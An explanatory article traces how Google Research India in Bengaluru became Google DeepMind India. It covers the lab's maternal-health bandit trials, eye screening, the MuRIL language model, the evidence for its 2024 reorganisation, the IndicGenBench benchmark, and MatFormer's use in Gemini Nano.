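# How Google Research India Became Google DeepMind India

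## The Bengaluru lab before the move, 2019 to 2023

Google opened Google Research India, an artificial intelligence lab, in Bengaluru (Bangalore) in September 2019. Its researchers now work under the name Google DeepMind India, and much of what they do goes into Gemini, Google's main family of large AI models. In its first years, the lab belonged to a different part of the company and worked on Indian languages, public health, advertising and machine learning theory.

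Google then had two large centres of AI research. One was Google Research, the company's general research division. In *Google DeepMind* (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed its subjects, which ranged from algorithms and privacy to quantum computing, health and climate. The division included Google Brain, a team founded in 2011 to work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The other centre was DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis and two partners founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. DeepMind, which built the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure system AlphaFold, was separate from Google Research. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, while the rest of Google Research continued as before.

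The Bengaluru lab was part of Google Research and carried its name. In August 2022, Taneja and Tambe still listed their affiliation as "Google Research, India Research Lab" in *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program*.

Jay Yagnik, a Google vice president who had studied in Bengaluru, announced the lab on 19 September 2019. In *Google Research India*, Yagnik (2019) gave it two aims. The first was to do basic research in computer science and AI with Indian universities. The second was to apply that research to problems in health care, farming and education, and to make the apps and services that billions of people use more helpful. Yagnik gave product work only half a sentence, but it was part of the plan from the start.

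The computer scientist Manish Gupta led the lab, which VentureBeat (2019) described as Google's first AI lab in India. His background was in compilers, computer systems and video analysis. He held a chair at IIIT Bangalore, a technical university, and ran VideoKen, an education startup he had co-founded. Milind Tambe, a Harvard professor, took a joint appointment at the lab as director of "AI for Social Good", a title he later kept at Google DeepMind.

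### Eight groups and three goals

Google Research's team page for the lab, *India research lab*, dates from about late 2023, since it still labels some papers "to appear" at conferences held that December. The lab's staff were then divided into eight groups.

| Group | What it worked on |
|---|---|
| Advertising sciences | Search and advertising for people newly online, the "next billion users", with the results then going to other markets |
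| Cognitive modeling and machine learning | Learning systems that borrow from human cognition; models of users; personalisation |
| Earth observation science | Machine learning on images of the Earth's surface, mainly for adapting to climate change |
| Health | A mobile platform to collect health data, predict medical conditions and suggest changes in behaviour |
| Machine learning and optimization | Basic research on algorithms that stay reliable outside the data they were trained on |
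| Mixed-mode user understanding | Computer vision for health care, farming and accessibility |
| Multi-agent systems for societal impact | Public health, conservation and farming projects with social organisations in 17 countries |
| Natural language understanding | Indian languages, languages with little data, conversation, and reasoning about time |

The page listed sixteen people in Prateek Jain's machine learning and optimization group, fourteen in Partha Talukdar's language group, twelve in Aravindan Raghuveer's advertising group and seven in Tambe's group, which ran the projects with charities. Many of the staff, including six in Jain's group, were pre-doctoral researchers, who are recent graduates working in a lab before starting a doctorate.

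The lab had set five-year goals for scientific, societal and product impact. Its scientific goals were to model human cognition, understand where deep learning fails and make it safer and fairer, interpret images using personalised stores of facts, and study how people use computers. Its societal goals covered eye screening for diabetics, preventing heart disease and diabetes, and Tambe's work with charities on health, education and wildlife.

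Under its product goal, the lab named only Search, the voice helper Google Assistant, and the payment app Google Pay. It wanted Search to handle queries that mix two languages, and Assistant to handle India's range of languages, dialects and accents. It also wanted Assistant to handle conversations that need both knowledge and reasoning, and Google Pay to catch more fraud. A large part of the lab's applied research, including the work of the twelve people in advertising, served products that Google already sold or ran, and none of the lab's goals mentioned Gemini.

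### Choosing whom to call

The lab's best-documented early project was for ARMMAN, an Indian charity that works on maternal and child health. ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends women automated voice messages of a minute or two during pregnancy and for a year after the birth, timed to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90% of these women live below the World Bank's poverty line, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole project. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but the staff can reach only a small fraction of them each week.

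The first attempt relied on prediction alone. Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, working with researchers from IIT Madras, used the call records of more than 300,000 women to predict which of them were likely to stop listening (*Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2021). In a pilot, acting on these predictions raised measures of engagement by 61%. But staff could not decide whom to call each week from risk scores alone, because the list of women at high risk can be far longer than they can handle, and some of those women would not respond to a call anyway.

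So the team modeled the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines and has to decide which arms to pull. In the restless version, every machine keeps changing, whether or not anyone pulls its arm. Here each woman is an arm and each phone call is a pull. A woman is "engaging" in a given week if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. She has four probabilities of engaging the next week, one for each combination of her current state and whether she gets a call. The planner scores a point for every woman who is engaging in a given week and tries to maximize the total over time with a fixed number of calls, counting later weeks somewhat less.

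Computing the best plan for thousands of women at once is out of reach in practice. The usual shortcut, which Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, is to score each woman separately. Imagine that the planner receives a payment λ whenever it leaves her uncalled. If the payment is small, a useful call is still the better choice; if it is large, leaving her alone wins. The Whittle index is the smallest payment at which the two choices are worth the same:

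W(s) = inf{λ : Q(s, no call, λ) = Q(s, call, λ)}

Here s is the woman's current state and Q is the total reward the planner can expect after that choice. Each week the health workers call the women with the highest indices. In an invented example, two women have both stopped listening. The first has a 70% chance of coming back without a call and a 75% chance with one; the second's chances are 10% and 40%. The first is more likely to come back after a call, but the call raises her chance by only 5 percentage points, compared with 30 for the second, so a good plan ranks the second woman higher.

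The probabilities were hard to estimate because few women in the records had ever had such a call. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) therefore sorted 4,238 earlier enrolees into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when nobody called, and estimated one set of probabilities for each cluster. A second model then assigned new women to clusters using registration details such as age, education, income and stage of pregnancy. With 40 clusters and two states, there are only 80 indices to compute, and a charity with modest computers can look them up.

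The field study began on 26 April 2021 and ran for seven weeks. The researchers divided 23,003 women at random into three groups of almost equal size. One group got the usual service, in which ARMMAN called only women who had asked for a call. In the second group, health workers also called about 225 women a week in order of enrolment. In the third, they made the same number of calls to women the bandit system chose. The callers did not know which group a woman was in.

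Mate and colleagues counted "engagement drops", which they calculated by subtracting the number of women still engaging each week from the number engaging at the start, then adding up the weeks. The group without extra calls accumulated 1,944 drops. Calling women in order of enrolment prevented 101 of them, or 5.2%, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.740). The bandit system prevented 622, or 32.0% (p = 0.044). Each drop is one woman missing for one week, so about 1,575 calls added 622 weeks of listening, or about one week for every two and a half calls. In the first week, all the system's calls went to women who had stopped listening, and 31.2% of them were engaging by week seven, compared with 13.7% of such women called in order of enrolment.

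The comparison between the two groups that received calls matters most for the method, because it separates the effect of choosing which women to call from the effect of the calls themselves. The bandit group had 28.3% fewer drops than the other called group, but the result missed the customary 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.098). The statistics were also shaky, because standard tests assume that people's outcomes are independent, and whether one woman gets a call depends on who else is in the pool. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024), Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, including Tambe, pointed out that the earlier method had no proven validity. It also had little power to detect an effect, because the many women who never got a call added noise to both sides. They instead compared the women who were called with those in the control group whom the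 system would have chosen.

*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) described two follow-ups, with 44,000 women in January 2022 and 15,000 in May 2022. The system did not prevent a significant number of drops in either, even though the May model predicted the women's behaviour more accurately than the 2021 model had. The team concluded that overall accuracy was the wrong target, since errors matter mainly when they change who gets a call. It had already begun to train the prediction model directly on the quality of the resulting call list, an approach known as decision-focused learning. In a six-week trial with 9,000 women, this version cut drops by 31% compared with making no extra calls, while the older version cut them by 10%.

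ARMMAN put the system into regular use in April 2022 under the name SAHELI, Hindi for a female friend. The team expected it to serve a million women by the end of 2023, according to an abstract on Milind Tambe's Google Research staff page. It had served a little over 350,000 by the time the project ended in the summer of 2025, according to the 2026 review by Verma and colleagues. The review also has the only evidence on health behaviour, from interviews with 1,554 women three months after their due dates. Women who had received calls were somewhat more likely to still be taking calcium (a score of 0.306 against 0.244) and to know their baby's birth weight. The difference for iron tablets was in the same direction, but at p = 0.098 the evidence for it is weaker than the review's word "significant" implies.

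### Eye screening and MuRIL

The lab also counted screening for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes, among its contributions, but the work began before the lab opened. According to Google's *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy with AI*, it started when Varun Gulshan, a Google researcher from India, asked a colleague for a medical project that might help his home country and received hundreds of retina scans from an Indian hospital. Aravind Eye Hospitals started working with Google and its sister company Verily on screening in 2018. Gulshan later led the Earth observation team, according to Google Research's *Varun Gulshan*.

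The software grades the disease from a photograph of the retina and refers patients at moderate severity or worse. By 2025 it had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's grades with those of US eye specialists for a random sample of 4,537 patients. Among photographs clear enough to grade, the software caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly graded 96.4% of the rest as not severe. It graded the four severe cases it missed as moderate, so it still referred those patients. About half of the patients it graded as severe did not have severe disease, and the designers accepted these false alarms in order to miss few severe cases. Picture quality was a larger practical problem. The software could not grade 21% of the photographs overall, or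 about a third of those from patients over 60. The sample also left out photographs on which the specialists failed to agree, which were presumably harder to grade.

The lab developed its own language model, MuRIL (Multilingual Representations for Indian Languages), which covers 16 Indian languages and English. Language models of the time were often trained on a hundred or more languages at once, which left little room for Indian ones. They also did badly with Hindi typed in Roman letters, as many people write it on their phones. In its December 2020 announcement, *L10n*, Google presented support for such text as a main benefit of MuRIL.

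Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues (2021) based *MuRIL* on BERT, an earlier Google design that learns by guessing hidden words. They added Indian-language passages paired with English translations or with versions in Roman letters, so that the model would learn to connect the two. To keep Hindi and English from swamping the other languages, they repeated each language's Wikipedia text (N/n)^0.7 times, where n is the amount of text in that language and N is the amount in the language with the most. If a language had a hundredth as much text as the largest, its text appeared about 25 times.

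The researchers then trained MuRIL on tasks in English and tested it in Indian languages. It averaged 68.6 across seven tests, against 59.1 for the multilingual version of BERT. On four tests of Indian-language text in Roman letters, MuRIL scored 48.9 and multilingual BERT 21.1. Much of that gap arose because multilingual BERT had not been trained on such text. *IndicXNLI* (2022) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. MuRIL did best across the Indian languages, beating even XLM-RoBERTa, a stronger multilingual model than BERT. Google used MuRIL to improve its Assistant, in line with the lab's product goal.

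MuRIL had 236 million parameters, which was small by later standards, and was built to analyse text rather than generate it. By October 2023 Talukdar's group had moved on to large language models. He told the computing society ACM (2023) that the group was looking for ways to extend such models to languages with little or no text on the web, and was working on models of speech and text for more than 100 Indic languages.

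## When and how the lab moved, April 2023 to late 2024

Google moved its Bengaluru lab from Google Research to Google DeepMind in 2024, most probably between April and July. There is no known public announcement of the move, so the date is inferred from job titles, job postings and the affiliations on researchers' papers. Google reorganised its AI research in April 2023 and again in April 2024, and the evidence fits the second reorganisation much better.

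### The two reorganisations

Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team on 20 April 2023. Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and his first large project was the series of models that became Gemini. James Manyika, who already ran Google's Technology and Society teams, took charge of the rest of Google Research. Google Research kept responsible AI, the company's term for work on making AI systems safe and fair.

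Pichai's reason for the merger was that a single team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that building more general AI also required closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. The merger had no obvious effect on Bengaluru, because Pichai's note transferred only the Brain team.

On 18 April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all Google Research teams focused on building models would join Google DeepMind. He wanted to bring the work that uses the most computing power together in one place and give Google's product divisions a single point of contact for models. The Responsible AI teams that he had left in Google Research in 2023 also moved, to be closer to the people building the models. Kachwala reported for Reuters that the change followed a series of job cuts and cost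 reductions at Google, even as the company was spending more on AI.

Google Research kept three areas: computing systems, including quantum computers; foundational machine learning and algorithms; and "applied science and society". Yossi Matias led Google Research and reported to Manyika. Its teams for computational photography and for AI that runs on phones went to a new division called Platforms & Devices. A researcher could therefore stay in Google Research or end up in Google DeepMind or Platforms & Devices.

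Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned India in any of these notes.

### Titles and papers up to April 2024

Two months after the merger, Manish Gupta was still running the lab under its old name. *In Conversation With Dr Manish Gupta, Google Research India* (Dhanrajani, 2023) introduced him as the lab's director on 15 June, and *Google is studying AI bias in Indian context* (Das, 2023) gave him the same title in the newspaper Mint on 29 June. The Mint interview accompanied a Google event in Bengaluru, where the company opened PaLM, the language model that preceded Gemini, to Indian developers. Both journalists had spoken to Gupta, so he was probably using that title. In February 2024, the programme for his talk, *The Transformative Power of AI and Open Challenges*, still listed him as "Director of Google Research".

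Researchers choose the affiliations on their own papers, whereas journalists and event organisers can copy an old title. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, January 2024) describes a method for combining two language models. Seven of its nine authors were on the Bengaluru lab's late-2023 staff list, including the group leaders Partha Talukdar and Prateek Jain, and all seven gave their affiliation as Google Research. Siddharth Dalmia, a co-author from outside the lab, gave his as Google DeepMind.

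A paper from Jain's group the following month was more specific about affiliations. The first version of *Tandem Transformers for Inference Efficient LLMs* (P S, Nair and colleagues, 2024) lists Jain, Praneeth Netrapalli and three colleagues under "Google Research, India", another author under Google Research in New York, and another under Google DeepMind.

These affiliations are the best evidence against a move in 2023. If the Bengaluru authors had belonged to Google DeepMind since the merger, two papers with different lead authors, nine and ten months later, would both have given their affiliation wrongly while giving their co-authors' correctly.

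The evidence from April 2024 is less precise. On ACM Bytecast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, the host introduced Talukdar as a scientist at Google Research India. The transcript was completed on 18 April, the day of Pichai's note, so the conversation took place no later than that, and the host was describing Talukdar's job just before the reorganisation or somewhat earlier.

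*INDICGENBENCH* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well language models write in Indic languages, also gives the affiliation "Google Research India". The paper dates from April 2024, and the affiliation is unchanged in an August version, although Gupta was speaking for Google DeepMind by then. Authors often don't update their affiliation when they revise a paper, and some deliberately name the unit where they did the work. The August version therefore doesn't show that Talukdar's group was still in Google Research that summer.

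### The new name, from July 2024

The earliest dated sign of the change is an interview that Business Standard printed on 22 July 2024. *India uniquely positioned to drive new AI innovations* (Abrar, 2024) presents Gupta and Seshu Ajjarapu as senior executives of Google DeepMind explaining its work in India. Abrar spoke to them in Bengaluru while Ajjarapu, a senior director who lives in the United States, was visiting for a Google developer event. In November, Businessworld gave Gupta's title as "Senior Director, Research, Google DeepMind".

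The interview shows where the lab's head worked by July, but not whether his staff had moved with him. A job advertisement from 2024 shows that one large group had moved by that autumn. In *Research Engineer, India*, Google DeepMind sought an engineer for the Machine Learning and Optimization team "at Google Deepmind India". The advertisement listed Tandem Transformers among the team's achievements, and Jain's group had published that work in February as part of Google Research. So this was the existing group in a new unit, not a second team that Google DeepMind had set up in Bengaluru with a similar name.

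Later advertisements used the new name for the whole lab. For 2025, Google DeepMind offered pre-doctoral researchers two years of work with "Google Deepmind India scientists and engineers". Its *Post-Doctoral Researcher, PhD, 2026 Start (Fixed-Term Contract)* made a similar offer to people with doctorates. The name seems to have come into use without a launch, and its form varied. The 2024 engineering advertisement used both "Google Deepmind India" and "GDM India". Google DeepMind's careers page now lists Bangalore as a location, along with London and the Bay Area.

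### Which reorganisation moved the lab

The main evidence for a move in 2023 is Pichai's 2024 note, in which he recalled that Google DeepMind had brought together Brain, DeepMind and "other researchers specifically focused on creating increasingly capable and general AI systems". Some people from outside Brain therefore joined in the first year, and a few of them could have worked in Bengaluru. But the whole lab did not move in 2023, because Jain and Talukdar, who led its two largest groups, still listed Google Research as their affiliation on papers from early 2024. Google might have decided on the transfer in 2023 and taken a year to carry it out, but no public evidence supports or excludes that.

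The 2024 reorganisation fits the dates, since it came after February, when the lab's researchers last clearly distinguished themselves from Google DeepMind in their papers, and before Gupta's interview in July. It also fits the lab's work, because by early 2024 its two largest groups were working on the design of large language models.

Tandem Transformers shows how far Jain's group had gone in this direction. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a large model is slow because it has to run in full for each token. Reading is much faster, since the model can process many tokens together. P S and colleagues therefore split the work between a large and a small version of PaLM 2:

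1. The large model reads the user's prompt and produces an internal representation of it, the lists of numbers in which a model encodes what it has read.
2. The small model writes the next few tokens, three in the main experiments, drawing on the large model's representation as well as its own.
3. The large model reads those tokens together and updates its representation.
4. The two models repeat the second and third steps until the answer is complete.

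The pair did about as well on standard tests as a medium-sized PaLM 2 model and ran 1.16 times as fast. The group also tried having the large model check every token the small one proposed, so that quality did not fall. After further training of the small model, this was at least 2.19 times as fast as the large model alone. Most of that gain came from the checking method, which other researchers had invented. The tandem design was 1.11 to 1.17 times as fast as the same method with an ordinary small model.

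The January paper was about adding a skill to a large model without retraining it. Bansal and colleagues left a large and a small PaLM 2 model unchanged and trained only a set of connecting layers that let the large model use the small one's representations. In one experiment, the small model had memorised 25,000 pairs of letter strings and numbers. It could replace strings with their numbers 98.1% of the time but got only 4.2% of ordinary sums right. The large model got 73.7% of the sums right but had memorised none of the pairs. Once connected, the two could do sums written with the strings, even though the connecting layers had been trained on examples using only a fifth of the strings. In another experiment, connecting the large model to a small one trained on languages with little written text improved results in those languages by up to 13 percentage points on tasks such as arithmetic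 and translation into English.

Both projects started from models that other teams at Google had trained, but they changed how those models worked internally, which is close to what Pichai meant by building models. They also needed access to the company's largest systems, which Google was to build within Google DeepMind after April 2024. Talukdar told ACM Bytecast that "pretty much all of our work is centered around large language models". He said his group aimed to make these models inclusive and responsible, which included testing them for biases that matter in India, such as those involving caste. The group's model building and its work on responsible AI were therefore both grounds for moving it to Google DeepMind.

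Pichai's categories did not make clear where every group belonged, though. Google Research kept "foundational ML and algorithms", and Jain's group had described its work on the lab's team page as fundamental research in machine learning. Based on the note alone, the group could have stayed in Google Research or moved to Google DeepMind. Google could also have moved the lab by a separate decision in the same months, perhaps even shortly before the note. The link to the April 2024 reorganisation is therefore an inference from timing and subject matter, although a strong one.

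Reuters' *Google shifts Gemini app team to DeepMind* (2024) reported in October that the Gemini app team was also joining Google DeepMind. That change cannot have prompted the lab's move, because Gupta had by then been speaking for the unit for three months.

### Whether every group moved

Google's website is inconsistent about who works where. The lab's old team page, which lists all eight groups, is still online at Google Research in 2026. Prateek Jain's page on the site still places him at Google Research India, even though Google DeepMind was recruiting for his team in 2024. His page also lists papers from 2025, so the publications have been updated but the biography has not. The pages for Partha Talukdar and Pradeep Shenoy, the head of the cognitive modelling group, also give the old affiliation. But the page for Manish Gupta, the lab's director, describes him as a senior director at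 Google DeepMind who leads teams in India and Japan.

The biography in CeRAI's *Manish Gupta*, from a research centre at IIT Madras, still lists him as director of Google Research India. Divy Thakkar, a program manager who helped to set up the lab, describes himself as a founding member of "Google DeepMind India", applying the current name to a lab that opened before Google DeepMind existed. Affiliations on web pages therefore do not show who stayed behind or when the others moved.

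Setting these pages aside, there is good evidence that the core of the lab moved. The engineering advertisement covers Jain's machine learning group. Researchers from the language and cognitive modelling groups now list Google DeepMind India as their employer, and Talukdar still leads the language team there.

At least some applied work moved as well. Google DeepMind advertised a post in Bangalore, *Research Scientist, AnthroKrishi*, on a team that uses satellite data to map farming around the world. The team's subject would also have fit in Google Research under "applied science and society", so its place in Google DeepMind suggests that Google moved much of the lab as a unit rather than sorting projects by topic. However, the advertisement does not show when the team joined, and it could have moved later than the others.

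It is less clear where Milind Tambe's group, which worked with charities, ended up. The old Google Research page lists Tambe as a team leader, but he also has a title at Google DeepMind. Since the old page is out of date for other people, the Google DeepMind title is more likely to be current. Thakkar, who was listed as staff in Tambe's group, now works on research partnerships for Gemini at Google DeepMind in California. Their positions do not establish what happened to the rest of the group.

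No comparable evidence exists for the advertising and health groups. The advertising group worked directly for Google's search and advertising business, so it could plausibly have joined a product division. The Earth observation group's subject overlaps with AnthroKrishi's, but that alone doesn't show that its staff joined the farming team.

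## What the lab contributes to Gemini

In its job advertisements, Google links three of the Bengaluru lab's groups to large AI models: Languages, Machine Learning and Optimization, and Agents. The best-documented contribution is MatFormer, a way of training one model that contains smaller working models. Prateek Jain, who led the machine learning group, co-led the project, and Google used the method in Gemini Nano, the version of Gemini that runs on phones. Google has also reported large gains for Gemini in Indic languages, the Languages group's speciality, without naming the team responsible. The main evidence for the Agents group's contribution is an advertisement from June 2026.

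In these advertisements, Google describes its own work to attract applicants. They are good evidence of what it assigned to each group, but weaker evidence of what the group achieved.

### Languages and IndicGenBench

In September 2025, Google DeepMind had an advertisement online for research scientists in the Languages group. The group works on pretraining (the first stage of training, on very large datasets), post-training (the later stages that shape how a model answers) and evaluation. New staff would build and test Gemini's abilities across languages and cultures, in text, speech and images, with a focus on the Asia-Pacific region. In it, the company credited the group with improving Gemini's multilingual performance, but gave no figures. It also credited the group with "foundational contributions" to Google Translate's addition of 110 languages, which have more than 600 million speakers.

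The group's published work on evaluation includes IndicGenBench, its April 2024 test of writing in Indic languages. Singh and colleagues used professional translators to extend existing tests to 29 languages in 13 scripts. The benchmark has five tasks:

- summarising an English news article in an Indic language
- translating sentences between English and an Indic language, in both directions
- answering a question about a passage in the same Indic language
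- answering an Indic-language question from an English passage, in English
- answering the same kind of question in the Indic language

Most of the material is the same in every language, so a low score usually reflects the language and not harder questions.

The models tested in 2024 are now old, and none was a Gemini model. Singh and colleagues gave each model one worked example, then scored its summaries and translations out of 100 by how closely their character sequences matched a human version. PaLM-2-L, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, did best on most tasks. It averaged 21.2 on summaries in Indic languages, compared with 41.1 in English. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 17.6 and 30.3. Part of the gap between English and Indic languages may come from the task, since an English summary of an English article can reuse the article's wording.

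Translating into languages with little text online was harder than translating out of them. PaLM-2-L scored 56.9 when translating into the nine languages with the most text, such as Hindi and Bengali, but 41.9 for the 13 with the least, such as Santali and Bodo. The gap was smaller when it translated from these languages into English, with scores of 68.2 and 62.6. Native speakers who reviewed its output in Awadhi, Haryanvi and Chhattisgarhi found wrong verb endings and Hindi words mixed in.

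The language of the worked example also made a large difference. For summaries in the 13 languages with the least text, PaLM-2-L scored 17.5 with an example in the same language, 13.8 with one in Hindi and 0.6 with one in English. The last score was probably so low because the model wrote its summaries in English after seeing an English example.

Singh and colleagues also looked at tokenizers, the programs that split text into the tokens a model reads and writes. PaLM 2's tokenizer was not public, so they used OpenAI's, which split the average Pashto word into 4.1 tokens and the average Tibetan word into 19.9. The more tokens a language needs per word, the slower a model is in that language and the less room the prompt has for instructions and examples.

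### Gemini's Indic languages

Google later reported progress on several of these problems. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that generation of models, describes "dramatic gains in both quality and decoding speed" for Indic languages and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and attributes them to work on data and evaluation for these languages. Gemini had also become better at answering in the language a user asked for. The Languages group probably contributed to the gains, since data and evaluation are part of its job, but Google's description of them doesn't name a team or give scores for individual Indic languages.

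Tokenizers remained a weak point for at least one language. Google's downloadable Gemma 4 models use the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.5, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026), which adapted a small Gemma 4 model to Assamese, reported that this tokenizer breaks Assamese text into extremely small fragments. Gemini 2.5 must have split Assamese the same way, though newer Gemini models may use a different tokenizer.

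Google's language counts for Gemini are easy to confuse because they measure different things. The Gemini 2.5 report has four:

| What Google counted | Number of languages |
|---|---|
| Languages in the pretraining data, already reached with Gemini 1.5 | Over 400 |
| Languages in the audio used for pretraining | Over 200 |
| Languages that the text-to-speech models can speak | More than 80 |
| Languages in which the spoken-dialogue model can hold a conversation | More than 24 |

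A model can train on text in a language without learning to write it well, so the two larger counts are a poor guide to what users get. All four counts describe the models, not the languages available in the Gemini app or Gemini Live, its voice mode. They also don't show how many of the languages are Indic. They date from July 2025, and Google has released newer models since.

Gemini may have been trained on Indian speech from Project Vaani, in which Google and the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru record people speaking across India. Speech researchers elsewhere know the dataset, and *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Synthetic Speech Data for ASR Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a paper about it. But Google's account of Gemini 2.5's audio training names no datasets, so it does not show whether Vaani was used. The Gemma 4 report is no more specific about training data, but it includes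 speech-recognition tests of the two smallest models in twelve languages, of which Hindi is the only Indian one.

### How MatFormer works

Google DeepMind's job advertisement for Jain's old group, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning Optimization*, describes a team that tries to make large models more efficient to run and easier to adapt. According to the advertisement, the team has helped redesign "Google's latest foundational models" for this purpose, though Gemini is not named. Google DeepMind listed MatFormer among the team's breakthroughs, and it is the one that can be traced into Gemini.

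*MatFormer* (2023) is short for Matryoshka Transformer, after the Russian nesting dolls. It addresses the problem that developers usually train a language model in only a few sizes. Meta's Llama 2, for example, came in versions with 34 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Someone whose computers could handle 40 billion parameters had to settle for 34 billion or pay to train another model.

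MatFormer gets many sizes from one model by changing its feed-forward blocks. A transformer, the design behind most language models, consists of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks account for about 60% of a typical large model's size and computation, so shrinking them saves a lot. In MatFormer, the feed-forward block of size i computes:

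FFNᵢ(x) = σ(x · W₁[0:mᵢ]ᵀ) · W₂[0:mᵢ]

Here x is the list of numbers that represents a token, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights with one row per neuron. The notation [0:mᵢ] means the first mᵢ rows, and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each neuron's value. To run a smaller block, the model uses only the first mᵢ neurons.

Suppose that each layer has 4,096 neurons and that the designers want it to work with 2,048, 1,024 or 512 as well. At each training step, the program picks one of the four sizes at random, uses it in every layer and adjusts only the weights involved. If all four sizes are equally likely, the early neurons get much more practice than the late ones:

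| Neurons | Sizes that use them | Share of training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 512 | All four | 100% |
| 513 to 1,024 | 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 | 75% |
| 1,025 to 2,048 | 2,048 and 4,096 | 50% |
| 2,049 to 4,096 | 4,096 only | 25% |

The first 512 neurons have to work both alone and as part of the larger blocks, so training pushes the most important information into them. Cutting an ordinary model down to its first 512 neurons would damage it, because those neurons were never trained to work without the others.

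Training uses the same size in every layer, but the layers can have different sizes afterwards, which the researchers called Mix'n'Match. With four choices for each of 28 layers, one training run yields 4²⁸ possible models, or about 72 quadrillion. The researchers recommended keeping the sizes similar and putting the larger ones in later layers. For example, a model with 14 layers of 1,024 neurons followed by 14 of 2,048 has 43,008 neurons in total, as does one with 20 layers of 512 followed by 8 of 4,096. The first should do better because it is closer to the uniform models covered in training.

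### The 850-million-parameter test

In the main language experiment, the researchers trained a nested model with 850 million parameters and compared its four built-in sizes with four ordinary models trained separately. Training the nested model took no more memory or computing than training the four separate models. Its advantage was that it also provided sizes between those four without further training.

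All four nested sizes predicted text better than their ordinary counterparts and had higher average accuracy on 25 English tasks, but the margins were small. In wider tests on models with 78 million to 850 million parameters, the nested models were about 0.3% more accurate, with gains of up to 1.4% for the smaller sizes. The benefit of Mix'n'Match for flexibility was somewhat larger. A mixed-size model that used 55% of the full model's computing lost about 1% in accuracy, while the second-smallest trained size lost 2%.

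The nested sizes also gave the same answers as the full model more often than separately trained models did. This helps with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them, a method Jain's group also used with Tandem Transformers. On two tests, drafting with the smallest nested model made the full model 1.14 to 1.16 times as fast, compared with 1.08 to 1.10 times with a separate small model.

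The researchers found a larger benefit in image search. A system can process its stored images once with a large model, then use a smaller one for each new query, but only if both models represent images in compatible ways. When the two models were trained separately, accuracy fell almost to zero. A nested model 40% smaller than the full one lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

MatFormer was only partly a Bengaluru project. Aditya Kusupati led it with Jain, and the paper lists researchers from Google DeepMind, the University of Texas at Austin, the University of Washington and Harvard. The version that lists Google DeepMind cites research from 2024, so it is a later revision and does not show that Jain had left Google Research in 2023. The acknowledgements include Manish Gupta, the lab's director, and Praneeth Netrapalli, one of Jain's Bengaluru co-authors on Tandem Transformers.

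### From Gemma 3n to Gemini Nano

Google first offered MatFormer to outside developers in Gemma 3n, a downloadable model for phones and laptops. Gonzalez and Shivanna wrote in *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (May 2025) that MatFormer training had produced the smaller model nested inside the main one, and that the next generation of Gemini Nano would use the same architecture.

*Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025), published when Google released the full version in June, explained that Google had trained the smaller model, E2B, inside the larger one, E4B. Developers could download either, or cut out a model of intermediate size by choosing between 8,192 and 16,384 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They could also skip some layers, which the original Mix'n'Match did not involve. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* confirms that this is the same method by referring readers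 to the MatFormer paper.

MatFormer accounts for only part of Gemma 3n's efficiency. The names E2B and E4B refer to about 2 billion and 4 billion "effective" parameters, but the models have 5 billion and 8 billion in total. Most of the difference comes from per-layer embeddings, a separate technique that lets a device keep many of the parameters outside its fastest memory. MatFormer makes it possible in principle to switch between Gemma 3n's two main sizes while the model is running, but Gemma 3n could not do this at launch.

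Gemini Nano followed on Google's Pixel 10 phone in August 2025. According to 9to5Google's *Google did more than just switch to TSMC for Tensor G5* (2025), the phone's chip used MatFormer to run on-device models more efficiently, including the newest Gemini Nano. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on a Google podcast in which product manager Jesse Seed discussed the phone's Gemini Nano model, which had nearly 4 billion effective parameters. The report described MatFormer as letting a single model switch to a smaller one for speed. Sanseviero and Ballantyne had also labelled their diagram of the method "MatFormer in Nano V3", the version on the Pixel 10. A method that Jain helped to lead therefore reached a Gemini model on consumer phones. This evidence covers only Gemini Nano, not the much larger Gemini models that run in data centres.

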